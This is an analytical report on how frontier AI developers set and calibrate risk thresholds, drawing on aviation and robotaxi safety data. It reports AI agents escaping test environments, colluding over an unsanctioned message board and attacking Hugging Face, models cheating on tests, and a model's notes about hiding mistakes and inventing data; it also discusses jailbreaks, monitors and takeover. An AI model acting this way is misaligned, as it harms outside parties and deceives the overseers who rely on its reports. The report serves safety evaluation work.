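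A developer needs a risk model to convert a test score into a chance of success. A risk model sets out, step by step, how the harm would come about, with a probability for each step. Campos and colleagues suggest surveying experts, who could say, for example, which task a model would have to complete before it raised a criminal group's chance of getting malware into a large company by ten percentage points.

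*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* gives a fictional rule as an example. If a model scores 60% on Cybench, a cybersecurity benchmark, the developer needs a specified level of security to keep the yearly risk of $500 million in damage below 1%. According to a footnote, such links between scores and risks are still hard to establish. Whether test scores predict harm at all is a separate problem.

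Waiting is also not a practical way to confirm the tolerance. Under the zero-event bound, showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.1 a year would take 30 years without a success.

Aviation has the same difficulty with a much lower threshold. The US Federal Aviation Administration limits catastrophic failures, those that would prevent a plane from continuing to fly and land safely, to less than one per billion flight hours. A single plane would have to fly continuously for about 114,000 years to reach a billion hours. Showing this by testing alone would take three billion hours without such a failure. Engineers instead calculate the rate with fault trees, which work backwards from an accident to the combinations of failures that could cause it, and event trees, which work forwards from a first failure. They can measure how often a pump or a valve fails, but an AI developer has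 to rely much more on expert judgement to estimate, for example, how likely a novice is to obtain the right materials.

If airliners flew 100 million hours a year, aviation's limit would allow one catastrophic failure every ten years, the same rate as the tolerance in the weapons example. But a biological weapon could kill far more people than a plane crash, so the weapons tolerance would have to be much lower to limit expected deaths as strictly. Another difference is that a public regulator chose the aviation figure. Campos and colleagues think that regulators should in principle set the tolerance for AI too, through a democratic process, and that developers should publish their own until regulators do.

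### When an attacker chooses the inputs

A developer might try to confirm the 99% figure with the zero-event bound. If red-teamers make 300 attempts to get dangerous help and the safeguards stop them all, the bound is 3/300, or 1%, which seems to meet the tolerance exactly.

However, the bound assumes that future attempts come from the same mix as the tested ones. This is roughly true of a taxi tested on the streets where it will work, because pedestrians don't try to evade its camera, but not of an AI model whose attackers search for inputs that its safeguards miss.

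Suppose the safeguards fail for one in a million of the possible ways to phrase a dangerous request. If a tester picks 300 phrasings at random, there is a 99.97% chance that the safeguards will stop them all. But an attacker can keep looking until one works, then reuse it every time and share it. Skilled red-teamers also search, so if they find no phrasing that works, that is stronger evidence that the safeguards work than a random test would be. It still shows only that one team did not get through in the time it had, and does not give the failure rate against a more patient attacker.

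Jailbreaks, which are methods of getting past a model's safeguards, also make the attempts succeed or fail together when people share them. Suppose two sets of safeguards each let through 1% of attempts on average. The first lets through a random 1% every year. The second blocks every attempt for 99 years, and then a jailbreak spreads to all 1,000 people in the hundredth. Both average 0.1 successes a year, but the second set produces about ten in a single year, and a test in any of the other 99 years would have found nothing wrong.

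It may therefore be more useful to limit how long a jailbreak keeps working. In the same example, suppose one jailbreak a year reaches every attacker and attempts are spread evenly over the year. Successes then occur at a rate of ten a year while the jailbreak works. To stay within 0.1 successes a year, the developer has to block it within 1% of a year, which is less than four days. Anthropic's 2023 policy listed maximum response times to jailbreaks among its required safeguards, according to Karnofsky's primer.

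### How developers word their thresholds

The leading developers' published thresholds contain few numbers of this kind. Anthropic's CB-1 threshold depends on whether a model could "significantly help" people with basic training, and CB-2 on whether it could "functionally substitute" for scarce experts. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* defines High capability as one that "could amplify existing pathways to severe harm" and Critical as one that could open "unprecedented new pathways". Google DeepMind's 2024 framework, as quoted by Karnofsky, had a level for models capable of "significantly enabling a non-expert to develop known biothreats".

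None of the three defines the word that determines whether a model crosses the threshold. Suppose a trial finds that a model raises novices' success at a laboratory task from 2% to 6%. Two honest reviewers could disagree about whether that help is significant, because the model tripled the success rate but 94% of novices still fail. The standard for the required safeguards is equally undefined. OpenAI's must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, and a group of its own safety leaders reviews whether they do.

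Stelling and colleagues found the same pattern across the industry. All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining a risk tolerance, and their thresholds often depended on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" with no measurable condition.

Qualitative wording can be reasonable, because a number without a good risk model behind it can look more precise than it is. Karnofsky also considered vague tripwires practical in 2024, because models that failed easy tests were far from the danger point however the tripwires were read. But he warned that such wording would leave a lot of room for interpretation once models improved. This ambiguity matters now that Anthropic has judged that one of its models probably crossed CB-1.

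### Thresholds that move

Developers also revise their thresholds as models approach them. Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report lists the new wording of CB-2 among other changes. Anthropic says its models may already give significant uplift, so on a plain reading they might have crossed the previous threshold.

When Anthropic introduced its policy in 2023, it called the commitments its "current best guess" and predicted rapid course correction. In its report on the Claude 3 models, the company said that strict pass/fail criteria were hard to define with confidence, so it had deliberately set a low threshold for its weapons tests. Experts would review any model that reached the threshold and decide whether the danger was real or the threshold was too conservative, so loosening a threshold can be a legitimate outcome under such a policy.

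OpenAI's 2023 framework had four levels of risk, and the company could deploy a model only if safeguards brought its score down to "medium" or lower. OpenAI later reduced the levels to two and said this made the thresholds clearer and tied them to specific operational commitments. The new scheme is simpler, but requiring safeguards to reduce risk "sufficiently" sets a less definite target than "medium" did, even though OpenAI judged whether a model met either one.

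Stelling and colleagues criticize some companies for weakening their commitments without clear justification. Without a log of changes and the reasons for them, outsiders can't easily tell a sensible correction from an unjustified weakening. Stelling and colleagues also point out that several companies measure risk relative to their competitors, so the whole industry could lower its standards together.

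In the taxi fleet example, the 1.4% figure holds only if the company chose the limit of three before it saw the data. If the company keeps raising the limit, to four after the second incident and to five after the third, the fleet will never violate it.

A fixed risk tolerance would let developers revise a threshold without quietly accepting more risk. In the weapons example, a developer that wanted to raise its limit from a 0.1% success rate to 1% would have to improve its safeguards from 90% to 99% or admit that it now accepted ten times the risk. Stelling and colleagues similarly say that an explicit tolerance makes any weakening of standards visible.

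### OpenAI's perplexity proposal

Weapons thresholds cover only the dangers someone has thought of. In November 2026, OpenAI proposed basing shared limits on perplexity, a general measure of how well a model predicts text. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argued for this in *Perplexity and Intelligence* on 22 November.

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to each possible next token. Log-perplexity is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each actual next token, measured on text it did not train on. Lower values mean better predictions. Pachocki reports about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a recent model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics. Assuming natural logarithms, which are usual in this field, the typical probability given to the correct token rose from 37%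 to 40%, then 47%.

Pachocki expects more transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68, but says he doesn't know what they will be. He proposes that developers agree on a limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not cross it until they reach a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring models. His example is a successor to today's monitors, which read the reasoning a model writes out before it answers.

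OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, made this a company position on 30 November, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* sets out two principles: there should be evolving limits on how far AI surpasses people, and developers should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before they pass each successive capability threshold. The company calls perplexity, alongside other evaluations, "the most promising basis" for shared thresholds, and wants the criteria for passing the first one to focus on whether people can still monitor the models. It gives no value for that threshold.

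In SaferAI's terms, perplexity would be the KRI and monitorability the KCI. The proposal has no risk tolerance and no risk model to connect the two indicators. Its advantage is that a limit on perplexity could stop a model with a dangerous ability that nobody had thought to test for. This would address a weakness, since Stelling and colleagues found that most companies score near zero on commitments to look for unknown risks.

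Perplexity also misses much of the progress in AI models. Pachocki acknowledges that it does not register the drastic gains from step-by-step reasoning. thezvi points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar scores although they were almost three years apart, because nearly all of OpenAI's progress in between came from later stages of training. All of that progress could have happened without crossing a limit set just below GPT-4's score. thezvi still considers the measure highly useful, and Pachocki proposes combining it with others.

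Comparisons between companies are difficult too. OpenAI's figures come from its own internal code, which its competitors can't test their models on. Companies also divide text into tokens differently, and a model that uses longer tokens makes fewer but harder predictions. Measuring per character would remove the token problem, but the companies would still need a shared text that none of them had trained on. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports that Microsoft's AI chief also thinks the labs' scores aren't directly comparable. It also reports an objection from Google DeepMind researchers that a low score does not prove accuracy.

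Choosing a safety buffer would also be hard. Any text is partly unpredictable, so perplexity has a floor above zero, and nobody knows where it is. Pachocki expects that as models approach the floor, smaller improvements in the score will correspond to larger jumps in ability. A buffer of 0.05 might then be large enough far from the floor but much too small near it.

The safeguard half of the proposal is even less specific. International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) cites a Reuters report that Pachocki's essay did not specify the milestone, how to measure it or who would verify it. In a later statement, OpenAI narrowed the subject to monitorability but did not say how well people must be able to monitor a model before developers go further.

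## Checking warning signs against recorded harm

A limit on a test score or an error rate controls risk only if that number rises and falls with the harm it is meant to track. Companies that run driverless vehicles can check this against their collision records. Frontier AI developers have little recorded harm to check against, although the record grew in 2026.

### How driving companies correct a leading indicator

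According to Ratiu and colleagues, prompt 6.5.1.3 of UL 4600 highly recommends that a company use leading metrics to predict the risk that remains after its precautions, compare those predictions with what the lagging metrics record, and keep recalibrating the leading metrics. "Highly recommended" is two grades below "mandatory" in the standard, so a company has some room to leave this check out.

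The invented fleet of taxis with a camera and a lidar can illustrate recalibration. Its engineers allowed 100 joint misses per 100 million kilometres, where a joint miss means that both sensors fail to detect the same pedestrian. They assumed that 99 of those 100 misses would end harmlessly and one would end in a collision.

Suppose that after 500 million kilometres the fleet has recorded 400 joint misses, fewer than the 500 allowed. Under the engineers' assumption, four collisions with pedestrians would be expected, but there have been twelve. If the true average were four, the chance of twelve or more would be less than one in a thousand, so bad luck is unlikely to explain the excess.

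The right change depends on how the twelve collisions happened. If a joint miss preceded eleven of them, about 2.8% of joint misses lead to a collision instead of 1%, and the limit has to fall from 100 to about 36 joint misses per 100 million kilometres. If a joint miss preceded only four, the 1% estimate was right, but the other eight collisions had another cause. Perhaps the taxis saw the pedestrians and misjudged where they would walk. A stricter limit on sensor misses would not prevent those collisions, so the company needs a new indicator of how well the software predicts pedestrians' movements.

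Ratiu and colleagues propose automating part of this with "meta-SPIs", which measure how well the other safety performance indicators (SPIs) work. One flags any loss that occurs when no SPI lower in the argument has violated its threshold. It would have flagged this fleet's collisions, because the count of joint misses stayed within its limit throughout. Another flags failures of high-level claims that no low-level indicator predicted. Ratiu and colleagues also warn that a leading indicator can be correct but useless if it violates its threshold too late for anyone to respond.

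### What robotaxi crash records show

Much of the public evidence on robotaxi crashes comes from Waymo, which provides more than 95% of robotaxi rides in the United States. In *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles*, Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025) compared Waymo's driverless crashes up to January 2025 with those of human drivers in the same areas. The study appeared in the peer-reviewed journal *Traffic Injury Prevention*, though its authors work for Waymo. They based the human baseline on police crash records and adjusted it for unreported crashes.

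Waymo's vehicles had 85% fewer crashes with a suspected serious injury or worse (95% confidence interval 39% to 99%) and 96% fewer injury crashes between vehicles at intersections (95% confidence interval 87% to 99%). The first interval is much wider because serious injuries are rarer, which left the researchers fewer crashes to count.

Deaths are rarer still. Bauranov, in *A Crash Course for Robotaxis*, reports that Waymo had driven 200 million miles with two fatalities by February 2026, which he calls a somewhat better rate than that of human drivers. At the 2025 national rate of 1.1 deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers would have had 2.2 over the same distance. But the 95% confidence interval for Waymo's rate runs from 0.12 to 3.6 deaths per 100 million miles, or from about a ninth of the national average to about three times it. Even zero deaths in 200 million miles would not have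 settled whether Waymo's vehicles are less deadly than average, by the zero-event bound.

A company would therefore do better to calibrate a leading indicator against injury crashes than against deaths, though it would have to assume that whatever predicts injuries also predicts deaths.

An average can also hide a recurring fault. Bauranov, a former aviation safety researcher, points out that Waymo's cars illegally passed stopped school buses more than 20 times in one school year. Human drivers might do worse overall without making that mistake so consistently. He therefore argues that "fewer crashes than human drivers" is a poor standard, and that the aim should be to stop the same failure from happening twice.

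Crash counts also depend on honest reports. In October 2023, a Cruise robotaxi hit a pedestrian whom another car had thrown into its path, then dragged her 20 feet while trying to pull over. Cruise left the dragging out of its crash report. According to Bauranov, the US reporting order covers crashes but not near misses, sensor failures or system shutdowns. Outsiders can therefore see some of the harm but not the warning signs that should have preceded it, so only the companies can compare the two.

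### How well hard braking and near misses predict crashes

Because crashes are rare, researchers often study surrogates, which are more frequent events that may have the same causes. In *Near Crashes as Crash Surrogate for Naturalistic Driving Studies*, Guo, Klauer and colleagues (2010) tested near crashes as a surrogate, using recordings from about 100 cars fitted with cameras and sensors. The recordings contained roughly eleven near crashes for every crash. Near crashes and crashes tended to occur together, and the researchers found no evidence that their causes differed. However, when they used near crashes to estimate how dangerous a behaviour was, the estimates were too low. Most of the crashes were also minor, so the result is weak evidence about fatal ones.

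The evidence for hard braking is weaker. In *Do Elevated Gravitational-Force Events While Driving Predict Crashes and Near Crashes?*, Simons-Morton, Zhang and colleagues (2012) followed 42 newly licensed teenagers in Virginia for 18 months and measured how often each driver braked, accelerated or turned sharply. The correlation between that rate and the rate of crashes and near crashes was 0.60, so sharp manoeuvres accounted for only about 36% of the variation between drivers, though that would still help an insurer find risky teenagers. Most of the outcomes were near crashes, so the study largely used one surrogate for crashes to predict another.

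These results come from human drivers and may not carry over to software. Ben Simpson, a safety researcher at the British transport research organisation TRL, made this point early in the development of automated vehicles. A person who brakes hard was often inattentive, whereas an automated vehicle might brake hard because it detected a child sooner than a person would have. Simpson wrote that there was not yet enough data to establish how automated vehicles' leading measures relate to collisions, and there was no accepted definition of a near miss.

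The most widely used surrogate at the time was the disengagement, in which control passes from the automated system to a safety driver. The public easily understood the disengagement rate and took a low one as a sign of a safer vehicle. But a system will disengage more often in a crowded city than on a quiet motorway, so a company could halve its rate by changing where it drives, without changing the system's safety. Simpson considered traffic violations more promising, because they have a statistically significant relationship with collisions among human drivers.

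TRL looked for measures with a recognised link to harm and concluded that the industry would need several. Simpson described a catch-22, in which companies must collect data before they can know which data to collect, and advised them to start recording something.

### What frontier AI lacks

An AI developer that followed this advice would first have to decide what counts as harm. It is clear whether two vehicles collided, but counts of AI incidents vary with who is counting. METR documented 44 incidents in which AI agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. These ranged from fabricated results to escapes from a test environment. OpenAI published six of its own cases when it launched a reporting scheme. California's attorney general, who sued the company in November,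 alleges 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The three counts cover different companies and periods, and nobody could add or compare them without a shared definition.

A crash rate also needs a measure of exposure, which in driving is distance. AI has no obvious equivalent. Suppose two developers each record ten unauthorised actions in a month. One developer's agents did a million tasks of five minutes each, and the other's did 10,000 tasks of ten hours each. The second developer's rate is a hundred times higher per task but slightly lower per hour of work, at 1.0 per 10,000 hours against 1.2. Either measure is defensible, and the choice determines which developer looks more dangerous.

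It is also unclear what rate would be normal. Kusano and colleagues could compare Waymo with human drivers because the police had recorded human crashes. No similar record exists of how often software engineers break into systems they have no permission to use, or cover up their mistakes. An AI agent also does things that no single employee does, such as working alongside hundreds of copies of itself, so a human baseline might not mean much even if someone compiled it.

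Conditions change too quickly for a long record to accumulate. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* explains that changes in users, tasks and settings make models harder to compare, and that rare failures may take prolonged observation to detect. Automated vehicles have a milder version of this problem because companies regularly update their software. OpenAI partly addresses the problem for AI models by having different models continue the same set of real conversations. This keeps the tasks constant, but the model's surroundings become partly simulated.

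The last difficulty is that the worst outcomes are too harmful to let happen repeatedly just to check a warning sign. The taxi company learned that its 1% figure was wrong by studying twelve collisions, but nobody would accept twelve engineered pandemics to calibrate a biology test.

### The incidents of 2026

The year's best-documented case began in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing how well its agents could find and exploit security weaknesses. The agents got out of their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two METR staff members and a contractor from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's offices for METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). According to Mint's *AI agents going 'rogue' should prompt the world to think*, they found that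 about 1,200 agents that should have been working separately had found an unsanctioned message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 eventually took part in the attack.

The record is large but not entirely reliable. According to Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026), the investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack, because reading everything themselves would have been "completely infeasible" in the time available. They did not notice the model lying, but were not confident that they would have noticed if it had.

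OpenAI's 1,200 agents were reading one another's messages, so one agent's decision influenced the next. Statistically, this is closer to a single event than to 1,200 separate ones, so the 700 agents that attacked outside companies don't establish that 58% would do so whenever they get the chance. Similarly, if 700 taxis crashed in one afternoon because of the same faulty update, the company would have learned about one fault.

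The evaluation also differed from ordinary use. OpenAI ran it without the classifiers that block risky activity in its products, to measure the models' maximum ability. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the activity to a research model that OpenAI used only internally. Some of the hacking tasks were impossible as set, which gave the agents a reason to look for another way to pass.

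Anthropic, Meta and Google disclosed breaches involving their own models in 2026. Anthropic's models broke into three outside organisations during misconfigured cybersecurity evaluations, as Anadolu Agency (2026) reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*. These disclosures show that the problem affects more than one company, but a list of breaches can't show how common they are without a denominator, such as the number of evaluations run. A company that runs more evaluations, or looks harder for misbehaviour, will have more to disclose.

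The UK AI Security Institute reported unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 test runs, which is 8.2%, with a 95% interval from about 4.5% to 14.4%. The interval covers only how much the result might vary if the Institute repeated the same runs, not how those runs differ from everyday work. Nobody knows what proportion of everyday tasks give the model an opportunity to overstep. Suppose that one in 1,000 does, while every test run did. If the model behaved the same way in both settings, it would overstep in about 8 of every 100,000 everyday tasks.

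OpenAI reported that, during training, GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes wrote notes to its later self about hiding mistakes and inventing missing data. Such notes appeared in roughly 2% of the model's internal summaries, and in a much smaller share of GPT-6 Astra's, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Rolls Out Formal Reporting Framework*. This rate can be tracked from one model to the next, but it measures behaviour in training, and a note about hiding a mistake is a warning sign, not yet a harm. OpenAI also cautions that its six published cases "shouldn't be considered reflective of how often misalignment occurs", as ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* reports.

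A rate of misbehaviour in deployment may soon be possible to calculate. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that the company now monitors its frontier models across most internal and external deployment settings, so it could count both the tasks and the violations its monitors find. But it would need to know how many violations the monitors miss. Safeguards that block an action partway also complicate the count, because nobody sees what the model would have done next.

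### Whether near misses can stand in for catastrophes

Even without a rate, incidents like these might serve as near misses. Confidential reports of close calls have been one of aviation's main sources of safety data since 1976. If AI agents break into a company and do limited damage, developers can study the event without waiting for a catastrophe.

This works when the near miss and the catastrophe have the same cause and differ only in circumstances. For example, Bauranov describes a Waymo car that struck a metal barrier while turning, eight months after the Cruise vehicle dragged the pedestrian. The Waymo car tried to reach the roadside with the barrier caught on it and damaged five parked vehicles on the way. Nobody was trapped underneath, but the fault was similar, since both vehicles kept moving after a collision when they should have stopped. Fixing that behaviour in response to the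 Waymo crash might well prevent another dragging.

Some evidence suggests that the Hugging Face attack also had a cause that could produce worse events. OpenAI's agents cheated on tests unrelated to cybersecurity, including one on a protein database and one on a spreadsheet. Jeffrey Ladish of Palisade Research, which studies AI agents' abilities and motives, thinks this suggests that the problem has deeper causes, according to Newsbeast's *Πράκτορες τεχνητής νοημοσύνης της OpenAI συντονίστηκαν μόνοι τους*, a Greek news report. If a general tendency to pass tests by any available means caused all of these events, more capable agents with the same tendency could do much more damage.

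Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, went further, writing that the incident felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover", compared with the incidents of six months earlier. That is an informed judgement of the event's severity, but there is no record from which to calculate the percentage. A takeover might require abilities or motives that these agents, which were trying to pass a test, did not have. An AI system that aimed to seize power would have reason to avoid conspicuous attacks beforehand, so the number of such attacks might fall as the danger rose.

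The attack is hardly a near miss for other catastrophes. A developer can learn almost nothing from it about whether a novice could build a biological weapon with a model's help, because that depends on what information the model can provide, who asks, and whether its safeguards block the request. A near miss for that risk would be something like a person getting serious help from a model and then failing in the laboratory, which that person would be unlikely to report.

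METR wants developers to log incidents systematically and to have independent researchers lead or closely review investigations of the worst ones, according to The Decoder. The investigators would look for the motives behind the misbehaviour, how training produced them, and whether the agent would have gone further in other circumstances. The answers would help establish whether an incident shares its causes with something worse, which a count of incidents cannot do. Investigators would need to rerun the models under varied conditions, and METR asks for the access to do so.

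### Replaying the attack through newer monitors

OpenAI has made one direct comparison between a warning system and a recorded harm. Its behavioural monitors were not running during the July evaluations. After expanding them, the company ran the agents' recorded activity through the new system, as *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes. In this test, the monitors alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped, according to Business Today. That was more than 30 hours before the agents breached Hugging Face's systems in the original incident.

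In UL 4600's terms, the monitor's alert is the leading indicator and the breach is the lagging one. The replay measured the time between them. A lead of 30 hours gives an on-call team ample time to respond. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments*, OpenAI believes its responders could have interrupted the agents well before they reached external services.

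OpenAI built the new system after studying this attack, so it knew what the monitors had to catch. The monitors may well work against other attacks, but the replay is weak evidence that they do. Diario TI's *OpenAI*, a Spanish-language news report, adds that the replay is the company's own reconstruction and that no one has published an independent validation of it.

Replaying one attack also doesn't measure how often the monitor raises false alarms. Suppose, for illustration, that a monitor flags every real escape but also one in 1,000 harmless runs, and that the company has 200,000 runs a day. Its responders would receive about 200 false alarms a day, and a real one might go unread for a long time. To calibrate the monitor, OpenAI would have to replay ordinary days as well as the day of the attack.

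The hardest part to reconstruct is whether people would have acted on the alert. *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack* (Metz and Stone) reports that OpenAI's models had reached the open internet by 26 May and that an internal team noticed. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a cybersecurity tool raised another alert on 27 June. The company has since acknowledged that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. An SPI for the claim that no agent leaves its test environment, with a threshold of zero, would have been in violation more than a month before the attack, but in May OpenAI lacked a rule about what to do next.

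Hindsight also makes that SPI look more predictive than the evidence supports. We know that the escape in May came before a serious attack, but not how many other escapes had no attack after them. If there were a hundred, each escape would be a much weaker sign of an attack. The record therefore has to include harmless cases as well as harmful ones.

An incident in September comes closer to a fair test because OpenAI's monitors were running at the time and nobody knew in advance what would happen. A model in training reached the live internet from an environment that should have been isolated. The monitors flagged it within 15 minutes, a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, and the company then paused some of its training. The incident shows that the system can work on a new event, but not how often it fails, since an escape that the monitors missed would not appear in this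 account.

OpenAI does collect some data on misses. The first layer of its system consists of probes, small classifiers that look for suspicious patterns in a model's internal activity. According to Diario TI, the company also sends a random 5% of the traffic that the probes do not flag to the next layer, where another model reviews it. Suppose the probes pass a million exchanges as harmless, and the reviewer finds 10 violations in the 50,000 it receives. If the reviewer catches every violation, the probes have missed about 200 in total. A company could repeat the calculation each month and retrain the probes when the figure rose, much as the taxi company corrected its limit on sensor misses. The reviewer needs checking as well. A violation that appears in one exchange in 10 million would also usually fall outside the sample.

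OpenAI has also compared how often models respect warnings in tests and in production. Models that often reason about what a test is looking for respected warnings more often in production than in comparable tests. This surprised OpenAI, because evaluation awareness is usually expected to make a model behave better in tests. Models with better test scores still tended to do better in production.

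The scores therefore ranked the models fairly well but gave the wrong level for some of them. A ranking is enough for a developer that only wants to know whether its new model is better than the last one, but applying a threshold requires an accurate level. If a model ignores 5% of warnings in tests but only 2% in production, a 3% limit on the test result would block the model even though it meets that limit in real use. If tests underestimate the rate instead, a dangerous model could pass.

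### From an ideal experiment to quiz questions

Monitors can be checked against escapes because escapes have happened, but for biological weapons, developers have to create their own outcomes in experiments. The tests in Karnofsky's primer for the Carnegie Endowment range from an ideal experiment down to quiz questions. The ideal experiment compares people who have the model with a control group who have only search engines and textbooks. The control group provides the human baseline that the incident records lack.

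Results from one rung can also correct those from another, although Karnofsky presents the rungs mainly as increasingly practical substitutes. For example, a developer can turn transcripts of novices consulting a human expert into automated questions, such as a photograph of a failed step that the model has to diagnose. If novices with an expert do no better than novices without one, something is wrong with the idea that a lack of advice holds people back, and a high score on the questions would matter less. A model may also do well on the questions because it memorised similar ones in training. A laboratory experiment would be more likely to expose that error.

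*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, published in February 2026, reports a randomised trial near the top of the ladder. The researchers assigned 153 novices to work with or without AI models on laboratory tasks that stand in for parts of a dangerous process. Four of the 77 people with the models (5.2%) completed the whole sequence, compared with five of the 76 who had only the internet (6.6%).

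The models did not help novices to finish in this trial, which is good evidence against a very large benefit but only weak evidence against a moderate one. There were only nine successes, so the results are statistically compatible with a true doubling of the success rate, from 6.6% to about 13%. The researchers would have needed about 320 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling. The group with AI models also did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, though not by enough to rule out chance.

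A moderate benefit could matter. If 1,000 people a year try to build a weapon, as in the earlier example, raising their success rate from 1% to 2% would double the number who succeed from 10 to 20, before accounting for any safeguards.

The trial used models from mid-2025, which developers had replaced by the time the results appeared. It does not contradict Anthropic's later judgement that Claude Mythos Preview had probably crossed CB-1, because that model is much more capable. A developer could still use the trial to check its cheaper tests by running them on the mid-2025 models, which gave no measurable help in the laboratory, and recording their scores. If a new model scored about the same, the trial result would be some evidence about it. If it scored far higher, its score would be outside the range that anyone has checked, and the developer would need a new trial with more people.

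## When an indicator stops measuring risk

Checking an indicator against recorded harm or a laboratory trial helps only if the indicator still measures the same thing the next time someone uses it. This can change even when the company reports the number correctly. A company can change the number without changing the risk, a test can become too easy to measure a model's limits, and a model can behave differently when it detects that it is being tested.

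### California's disengagement reports

Until 2026, companies that tested automated vehicles in California had to report their disengagements to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) every year. State regulations (*Cal. Code Regs. tit. 13 § 227.50*) defined a disengagement as a switch out of autonomous mode because the technology had failed, or because safe operation required the test driver to take control immediately.

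Companies had to judge what safe operation required. If a test driver grabbed the wheel because the car seemed slow to notice a cyclist, the company could count this as a disengagement, or it could replay the scene in a simulation, find that the car would have stopped in time, and leave it out. Either could be an honest reading of the rule. The DMV later described the old rule as covering "any deactivation of autonomous mode", even a routine one, which is broader than the rule's text. Companies may well have disagreed about what the rule covered too.

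If every takeover had counted, a company that told its drivers to take over at the slightest doubt would have looked worse than one with the same software and less careful drivers.

The choice of roads also changed the figure. Suppose a car needs one takeover per 1,000 miles in the city and one per 10,000 miles on freeways. If a company splits 100,000 miles evenly between the two, it will have 55 takeovers. If it drives 90% of those miles on freeways, it will have 19. The reports gave the type of road for each disengagement, but only total mileage for each vehicle, so outsiders generally couldn't work out a separate rate for city streets.

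On 28 April 2026, the DMV announced new rules in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*. Its *Final Statement of Reasons* says that disengagement reports gave no meaningful insight into safety. Companies with test drivers must now report system failures every month. The DMV's *Express Terms* (2026), a late draft of the rules, defines a system failure as a malfunction that prevents the automated system from driving reliably. Companies must report failures that led the test driver to take over, "irrespective of the results of simulations". Companies still decide whether the driver was responding to a malfunction, but the DMV can ask for sensor data from the 30 seconds before the takeover.

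The rules that the California DMV adopted require each failure report to give the location to within about ten metres, but they still don't require companies testing vehicles to break down their mileage by type of road. Readers therefore can't calculate a failure rate for each type of road from the required data.

Another new requirement leaves companies almost no room to judge which events count. On roads with a speed limit of 35 mph or higher, they must report every time the automated system brakes at more than 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second and loses at least 3 metres per second of speed. But engineers could still reduce the number of reports by making the car brake more gently in emergencies, which would increase the risk. From 20 metres per second (45 mph), a car needs 40 metres to stop at 5 metres per second squared and 25 metres at 8.

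### Running out of hard tasks

METR's time horizon for a model is how long a person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. METR times people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and has the model attempt the same ones. The usual calculation assumes that the model's chance of success p falls with the human time t according to ln(p / (1 − p)) = a − b × log₂(t), where a and b are fitted to the results. At p = 50% the left side is zero, so the time horizon is 2^(a/b).

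This works well only if the tasks include some that the model usually fails. Suppose the longest tasks take people 16 hours and the model still completes 70% of them. The 50% point then lies beyond the data, and its position depends on how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If each doubling of task length lowers the left side of the formula by 0.6, the horizon is about 43 hours. If the drop is 0.3, the horizon is about 113 hours. With few long tasks, it is hard to tell from the results which slope is right.

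Something like this happened with Claude Opus 4.6. METR estimated its time horizon at 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) explains that the interval was so wide because the model could solve some of the hardest tasks in the set. By May 2026, METR was calling measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its existing tasks.

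The June evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol added the problem of cheating, which METR (2026) defines as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task forbids. In one task, for example, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. It cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup. METR calculated the horizon in three ways:

- Counting cheating as failure gave 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5 to 40.
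- Discarding the attempts that involved cheating gave 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400.
- Counting cheating as success gave more than 270 hours.

The rule for scoring cheating can greatly change a model's measured success rate. Suppose a model attempts ten long tasks, solves three honestly, fails three and cheats on four. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 50% if those attempts are discarded, and 70% if cheating counts as success. The task length at which the model succeeds half the time could therefore be below, at or above the length of these tasks.

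METR does not consider any of its three figures a robust measurement. It still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement, based on the long-term trend and on scores OpenAI supplied from other benchmarks. A safety case claiming that the model cannot automate AI research would need to cite that evidence, because the time horizon no longer supports that claim.

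Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of claims about AI progress, argues in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that the tasks have not really run out, because models still have plenty of room to improve if they have to succeed 80% or 95% of the time. Raising the required success rate is a sensible way to get more use out of old tasks, and it suits risks that depend on a model working reliably. It is less reassuring about an attacker who can keep trying. If attempts are independent and the attacker can tell when one has worked, a model that succeeds half the time has a 97% chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts.

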